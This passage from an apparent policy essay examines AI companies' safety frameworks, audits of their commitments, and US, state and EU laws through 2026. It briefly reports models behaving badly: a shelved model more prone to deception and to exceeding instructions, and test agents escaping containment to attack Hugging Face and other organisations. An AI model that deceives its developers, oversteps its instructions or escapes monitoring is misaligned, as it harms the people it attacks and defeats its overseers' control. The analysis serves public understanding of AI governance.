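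The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the four ratings with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by meaningfully helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

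OpenAI also added an exception that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would make the world more dangerous and that OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce the danger. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception with looser conditions six months earlier.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
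|---|---|---|
| What a rival must do | Pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, which OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" |
| Effect on overall risk | Anthropic expected its own contribution to be small | OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase it |
| Minimum level of safeguards | None stated | More protective than the rival's |
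| What the company must do publicly | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Acknowledge the change and share evidence that its safeguards are still better |

OpenAI's minimum is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's stop 50%. The clause would let OpenAI drop to slightly above 50% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. It might well judge so, because anyone it turned away could try the rival.

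OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the clause among the improvements, whereas Anthropic had left its own exception out of its list of notable changes. Fortune (2025) reported objections to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said in the framework that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would address the problem through other policies. As with the military ban, OpenAI faced no visible sanction other than criticism.

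A less prominent change concerned audits. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards, at intervals that its own advisers or leaders would set. In 2025 it promised outside tests only for models that it decided warranted them, and only if the tests were "available and feasible". But it kept a clear rule for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

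### The pause of August 2026

That rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, a model is critical if it can attack many well-defended systems without human help, using previously unknown flaws, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

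OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also promised to slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had lasted two weeks and was OpenAI's first pause in development over safety concerns.

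It is hard to say whether OpenAI did more or less than it had promised. Fortune wrote that the company had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but OpenAI had told Axios only that it could not rule this out. As written, the promised halt applies to models that reach the threshold, so pausing over a possibility was stricter than OpenAI had promised. But OpenAI slowed work on Astra and paused only some of its activities, rather than halting completely.

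OpenAI probably had other reasons for the pause besides its promise. The pause followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved and that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the attack, but admitted that the attack had shown how urgent they were.

Outsiders can't easily check how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. TechSpot pointed out that the company never said when its slowdown had started or when it would return to a normal pace. Two weeks is short, but some of the new safeguards are ongoing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that they need a lot of computing power. Estimates put monitoring at about 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to do their work.

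Alan Chan of GovAI thought the slowdown broadly fitted OpenAI's published framework. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down alone "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. If he is right, even a brief pause is some evidence of sincerity.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not the length of any fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more cautious, noting that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time in future. Several of OpenAI's senior safety and ethics staff, including the head of its safety systems, had also recently left. Whatever their reasons,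 the company lost people who might have objected if it had broken its promise.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

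Of all these cases, this one comes closest to a precedent in the sense that Jennings used for constitutional conventions. OpenAI held back a finished model that it had planned to release. It is uncertain whether the company felt bound by a rule. The 2025 framework gives low levels of deception as one possible argument that a model is safe, but it sets no limit that a model must meet. The decision seems to have rested more on the judgement of OpenAI's staff than on a published threshold. Holding the model back may also have been good business, since few customers would want an assistant that deceives them and ignores their instructions.

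Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should be the one to make it. Jackson's objection applies to every restraint that held for reasons known only to the company. The public benefited from this decision but cannot know whether OpenAI would also scrap a more profitable model.

### The White House commitments of 2023

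Individual cases attract attention because they are dramatic, so they don't reliably show how often companies keep their word. Two groups of researchers have instead scored many companies against the same list of questions.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to monitor them.

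The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording where they could. For example, part of the seventh commitment became the question of whether a company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

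The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could score low without breaking its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything. Secrecy is especially reasonable for security, since describing how a company detects spies among its staff might help the spies. Some commitments also suited some companies badly, as several signatories mostly did not develop models and had few weights to protect. Apple signed less than six months before the study period ended.

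High scores can also mislead, because a company could earn points for advancing safety research it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet it and whether they changed anything because of it. Without such reports, even a perfect score would show only that a company's actions matched its promises, not that the promises had restrained it.

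### Twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, one of the easiest promises to check. Twelve kept the promise, but six others, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had not done so when researchers at SaferAI, a research organisation, completed their assessment.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or more researchers scored each framework, and two others checked the results for consistency.

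| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

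The other seven companies scored between 8% and 24%. SaferAI had helped one of them, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score.

The absolute scores are low partly because the standard is demanding: nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison. It shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had already written down. By that measure, the typical framework contains about a third of what the industry has shown it is willing to promise.

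Most of the frameworks used discretionary language about pausing, so most developers had no promise to pause as firm as the one Anthropic dropped. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained that promise. That version scored highest, but it was also the framework that its developer rewrote most thoroughly soon afterwards, so the detail in a framework doesn't show how long its promises will last.

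### How xAI and Google DeepMind changed their texts

Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new versions directly.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Committed to having outside experts test its safeguards | May give vetted outside experts uncensored copies of its publications |
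| xAI | Committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency | May notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that oversee decisions | Refers to the "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, such as doubling its pace from 2020 to 2024 | Compares the pace with "historical rates" |
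| Google DeepMind | Would update its safety arguments after further testing | May update them if it considers this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Had no provision about competitors | May justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors have already created |

Some of these changes could reflect learning. Anthropic found its threshold for faster AI progress difficult to apply, and Google DeepMind may have dropped a precise figure because it could not measure the pace of research that accurately. Learning less plausibly explains why a company would stop naming the councils in charge, although it may have reorganised them. A company might also have tightened its internal rules while shortening the public document.

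Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published a clear justification for its changes, so readers can't tell whether they were improvements or retreats. A company that made changes because it had learned something could easily say what it learned. Stelling and colleagues contrast the two companies with Anthropic, whose version 3.0 came with a long public explanation. An explanation doesn't make a change right, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

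The strongest evidence of a developer weakening its restraints comes from xAI, although the restraints were in a draft, which is not a promise. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The final framework appeared in August without them. Anthropic also changed requirements shortly before they would have applied, but xAI removed its thresholds after a model had already exceeded them.

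The second version of OpenAI's framework, from 2025, also dropped a useful commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed. In 2023 the company had a team assigned to this work. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks. A company can drop this kind of promise without attracting much notice, because nobody can point to a model that should have triggered it.

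### Documents and conduct

Both audits measure companies' disclosures better than their conduct. A company that kept its strict internal security secret would score too low, and one that published an impressive document but didn't follow it would score too high. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing those results.

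The two audits also gave OpenAI very different scores, 83% and 33%, because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for any adequate public evidence that companies had met loosely worded commitments, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies' written commitments with the practices of much older industries. A politician could quote the first score to praise OpenAI or the second to criticise it.

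Rankings also depend on what researchers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, with 21% against 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considered evidence other than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. A good score for a framework is weak evidence that its procedures are good. A company could define its danger thresholds clearly but set them so high that no model reached one until it was too late.

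An audit of conduct would require access to test results, release decisions and the staff who made them. For the most important promises, it would also require a case in which keeping the promise meant a significant sacrifice. The presidential custom was tested this way only two or three times in 144 years. The developers' promises are much newer, and the Astra decisions of 2026 are among the few tests that outsiders can observe.

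### Whether one retreat leads to another

Google dropped its pledge on weapons thirteen months after OpenAI lifted its military ban. That order offers some support for the idea that one developer's retreat leads others to retreat, but Google did not cite OpenAI. Google also went further than OpenAI, whose new policy had still prohibited developing or using weapons. Both companies faced the same growing interest from the Pentagon, which could easily have caused both changes.

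The evidence is better for the exception about rivals. Anthropic added one in October 2024, OpenAI followed in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a provision about competitors later that year. OpenAI had certainly read Anthropic's policy, because OpenAI says in a footnote to its framework that its new system of reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallels Anthropic's. But it did not credit Anthropic with the exception. METR had recommended something similar to developers in 2023, so all three companies may have taken the idea from METR.

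That footnote also shows that companies copy each other's safeguards, since OpenAI adopted Anthropic's reports at the same time as an exception like Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worried that competitors might copy only the weaker parts of version 3.0, but OpenAI's earlier borrowing gives some reason to hope that they will copy the stronger parts too. Reports and exceptions are not equally valuable, however, because a report helps outsiders see a risk that an exception allows the company to increase.

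The relative standards in these clauses could make retreats spread in future, even if they have not done so yet. If one developer lowers its safeguards, every competitor with such a clause may do the same without breaking its own rules, and the first to do so would give the next one grounds to follow. In the earlier model of rival firms, racing spread because firms benefited from it, but under these clauses retreats could spread even among companies that follow their written policies strictly.

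The period after February 2026 provides the most direct test of whether Anthropic's retreat ended the restraint for everyone. OpenAI neither dropped its own rule about halting development nor ignored it when Astra approached the Critical threshold. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that went beyond what the law required. In August it slowed development and cited the framework as a reason.

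OpenAI's conduct nearly refutes the prediction that one breach ends a restraint for everyone. However, Anthropic revised its promise instead of breaking it, and nobody has shown that the revision was profitable. OpenAI's pause was short and followed an embarrassing cyberattack. By then California could also fine a large developer for violating its own published framework, so OpenAI's promise was no longer purely voluntary. At most, the evidence shows that a leading company's retreat did not cause the restraint to collapse immediately.

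OpenAI also said in August that it planned to revise its framework. A new version that kept the rule about halting development would be stronger evidence than the pause, because OpenAI would be renewing the promise after learning what keeping it required.

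## State and European laws that make safety frameworks binding

OpenAI's safety framework was partly binding when the company slowed work on Astra in August 2026. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has allowed the state to fine large AI developers for breaking their own published safety rules. A similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027, and the European Union has gone further in some respects. But SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing its promise to pause, even though the law was already in force.

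### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects model weights. It must also cover models that only the company's staff use. The law addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It doesn't set the danger thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

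New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to similar frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, because she thought its duties were too broad and too vague. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the act close to California's but also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York can therefore make its requirements more detailed without passing another law. California's legislature removed a similar power for its attorney general from SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

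The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to write a framework and follow it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show the European Commission by other means that it does.

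| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers above the same revenue threshold | Companies offering models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What the company publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Its framework and similar disclosures | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk; fuller versions go to the Commission's AI Office |
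| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| May it rewrite its framework? | Yes, with published reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, with a record of what changed and why |
| Who enforces the law | The state attorney general | The state attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
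| When it took or takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

The EU's maximum fine for a large developer is far higher than California's. The EU could fine a hypothetical developer with annual sales of $20 billion up to $600 million. A single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or about 26 minutes of sales. California could count several violations, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity. Even so, a company that expected a release to earn hundreds of millions of dollars might treat the California penalty as a price, as parents in Haifa seem to have treated the day-care fine.

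### A promise that binds until the company changes it

SB 53 gives legal force to whatever the developer has promised. Suppose a framework bars the company from releasing a model that can help make biological weapons unless expert testers have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If the company releases such a model without those tests, the attorney general can seek a penalty. If the company deletes the rule first, the release no longer violates its framework. The company doesn't need anyone's permission to make that change, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

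The 30-day period may leave a gap, because a company could change its framework on the first of the month, release a model on the second and explain the change at the end of the month. The law requires a company to publish the framework it follows, so the attorney general might argue that the old version still applied until the new one was public, but a court would have to decide.

Legislators knew they were leaving much to the companies, and wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that they wanted more transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, defends this choice because companies hold much of the technical expertise and a government that fixes detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones. The report argues that the law should first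 produce evidence about the risks, which legislators can use to write better rules later.

Verification under California's SB 53 is limited. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires them to describe and justify these redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could recover material that ordinary readers can't see.

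California has since tried to improve the supply of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for officially designated verification organisations. The other creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone outside it from auditing compliance with state law after that. OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready. The laws should make audits more credible, but a registry doesn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor.

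Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Promising to delay a release creates legal risk, while a framework that says the company "may consider" a delay is almost impossible to violate. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had replaced firm commitments with discretionary ones, though neither company gave a clear reason and the changes may have had nothing to do with the law. If a large developer made such changes to its California framework today, it would at least have to justify them publicly, which is a real improvement on the voluntary system.

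### Anthropic's revision under each law

Anthropic removed its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, almost eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The law probably didn't apply to the change, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A developer can thus keep its most ambitious promises separate from its legally binding ones.

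If the promise had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish the revised version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both on the same day, so it could easily have complied. The attorney general could not have rejected the reasons just because they were weak.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If a developer had secretly decided never to pause but kept advertising a promise to pause, it could face a penalty even if the promise appeared only in a voluntary policy. The law exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Merely discussing a future change would not make a description of the current policy false.

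New York's law would have required much the same as California's if it had been in force. Regulators there might eventually demand more detailed reasons, but the act still lets the company write its own framework.

European law comes closer to requiring a pause. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, it must first reduce them and, where necessary, hold back or withdraw the model. Anthropic had signed the code, so this commitment still applied after it changed its own policy. It would have had to record what it changed in its European framework and why, and send the new version to the AI Office.

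The company still first decides what level of risk is acceptable. The code calls for measurable risk levels with a margin for error, and the Commission can challenge the company's judgement, but Anthropic might reasonably have adopted criteria that it could meet without a long pause. It could also have withdrawn from the code. The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk would still have applied, but only to models on the European market, so a company could in theory stop selling a model there and keep developing it. In February 2026 the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking these rules.

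| What the developer does | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a promise before it applies | Publishes the change with reasons; no penalty | Records the change and must still keep risks acceptable |
| Keeps the promise in its legal framework, then breaks it | Risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation | Risks a much larger fine if it has also failed in its duties under the act |
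| Never makes the promise | Breaks no rule by continuing | Must still assess and reduce systemic risks |

So the European rules would have set a vague outside limit on Anthropic's conduct. The American laws would have held it to a promise only while that promise remained in the relevant document.

### The stronger rules that legislators dropped

Both states had considered prohibiting developers from releasing certain models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of large models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to whether it was used in a high-risk setting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics also considered the shutdown requirement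 technically infeasible and a threat to developers who share their models openly.

California's SB 53 was narrower than the bill it followed, and New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version did not. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The earlier version would have let the state seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

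This supports the prediction that a written rule will be narrower than the restraint it replaces, though the reasons differ from those of 1947, when senators narrowed the Twenty-second Amendment to protect vice presidents who became president by accident. Newsom and Hochul wanted to avoid strict or vague duties for an industry whose technology was changing quickly. Unlike Congress in 1947, they also had no agreed number to copy, so companies and courts would have had to work out what a ban on "unreasonable risk" meant.

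### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In its report on the model's tests, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

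OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report released with the model.

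Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the highest scores in the world on tests of completing tasks on its own. OpenAI said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

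The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the accusation remains unproven. OpenAI's position would be stronger if it could produce documents from before the release showing that its staff had always read the rule this way. If they had adopted that reading only when the model was nearly ready, the "clarification" would look more like a change to the framework, and SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify such changes.

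Chafetz and Pozen observed that usually nobody has the authority to settle arguments about what a custom forbids. SB 53 lets a court settle disputes over a company's safety framework, but only the attorney general can sue under the act. If he doesn't, the company's reading prevails in practice.

OpenAI's cautious decision to treat the model as High without clear evidence exposed it to the accusation. If every precautionary label creates legal duties, a company may become slower to apply one. But Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law let OpenAI choose its own plan and change it as needed.

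### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different matter, the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta had served the company with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His lawsuit accuses OpenAI of using an escapable environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

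The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. This may be because SB 53 defines reportable safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring may also count if this shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An attack that copies data or damages a company's servers might meet neither condition.

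The older laws also let Bonta seek more remedies. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI could not rewrite a court order by itself, as it can a safety framework.

Bonta bases part of his argument on OpenAI's public statements that it tested models in secure conditions with close monitoring. He says these statements were misleading because the company ignored its internal policies. If a court agrees, it will have penalised a broken safety promise under a law much older than any AI framework. Developers' public promises therefore always carried some legal risk, although a company that openly changes a promise before acting, as Anthropic did, is much harder to accuse of deception.

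OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and new safeguards. Four campaign groups have made a similar claim against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike SB 53, but they generally have to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaigners.

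### The European inquiries

The European Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale in Europe, and impose fines.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected any organisation in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

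The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already contesting the act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code of Practice gives this argument some support, since its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code can't extend the act to activities the act excludes.

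If the exemption covers these tests, the EU's rules would be strictest when a model is sold and much weaker while it is still in the laboratory. Anthropic's old promise covered training as well as release. California's law is broader in one respect, because it requires a large developer's framework to address the risks of using its models internally, although the company again decides how.

### Laws that came before the retreat

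The two-term custom was broken before it became law, but for AI the laws came first. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, all before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI and Google had abandoned earlier restraints by then, but those concerned military work and surveillance, which these frameworks do not cover.

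Legislators were therefore codifying a practice that companies still followed. California and New York made published frameworks, which leading developers had invented, compulsory for large companies. This is closer to Jefferson's hope that a habit would eventually become law than to the reaction to Roosevelt. It also helps explain why the laws were mild. No broken promise in 2025 was as famous as Roosevelt's third term, and companies had less reason to resist a law that required what they were already doing.

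Writing part of a voluntary promise into law early may make the rest easier to abandon, because a company that satisfies the law may feel freer to drop commitments that go beyond it. Gould saw this hazard in writing down only part of a custom. The order of events in Anthropic's case is consistent with this, but the company's published reasons were about competitors and unclear tests, and there is no direct evidence that SB 53 influenced the decision.

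Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 also didn't lead to an obvious tightening of the law. The final RAISE Act, which Hochul signed a month later, was weaker than the version she had signed in December. She and the legislature had agreed on changes before Anthropic acted, so its retreat can't explain why they weakened the law, but they didn't reopen the agreement afterward.

The attacks of July 2026 had a greater effect. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to toughen a law it had once opposed. Bonta's lawsuit and the European inquiries also concern the attacks. California's audit laws followed within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, although legislators had been working on one of them since 2025. As with Roosevelt's third term, officials reacted to an event anyone could recognise. Few people outside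 the field had read the policy that Anthropic rewrote, but a company whose servers were under attack had good reason to complain.

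## Federal pledges and bills in the United States

The cyberattacks of July 2026 led the White House, as well as the courts, to take up AI safety. On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed a list of voluntary safety promises. The same day, a single senator blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. Neither the new promises nor the companies' earlier ones have so far become federal law, although members of both parties have drafted bills that would go further.

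### The accord of 29 September

The document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists the signers: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Trump. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had joined the White House commitments of 2023 but were not among these six companies.

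The companies promised four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
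2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

None of the four requires a company to stop, whereas Anthropic's old policy did and OpenAI's framework still does for the most dangerous models. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company has promised to fix it but may keep training and selling the model in the meantime. The accord is stricter on audits than OpenAI's framework, which since 2025 has promised outside tests only for models that OpenAI thinks warrant them.

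Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). These descriptions conflict, since courts enforce much of the American Constitution, while a promise that binds only morally is closer to the two-term custom before 1940. The accord is weaker than that custom was because it has no precedents behind it yet.

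The signatories acknowledged in the accord that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

### Deadlines and auditors

The accord had no dates at first. A government task force took charge of following it up and formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the six companies and agreed the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reproduces the White House statement that lists them.

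| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
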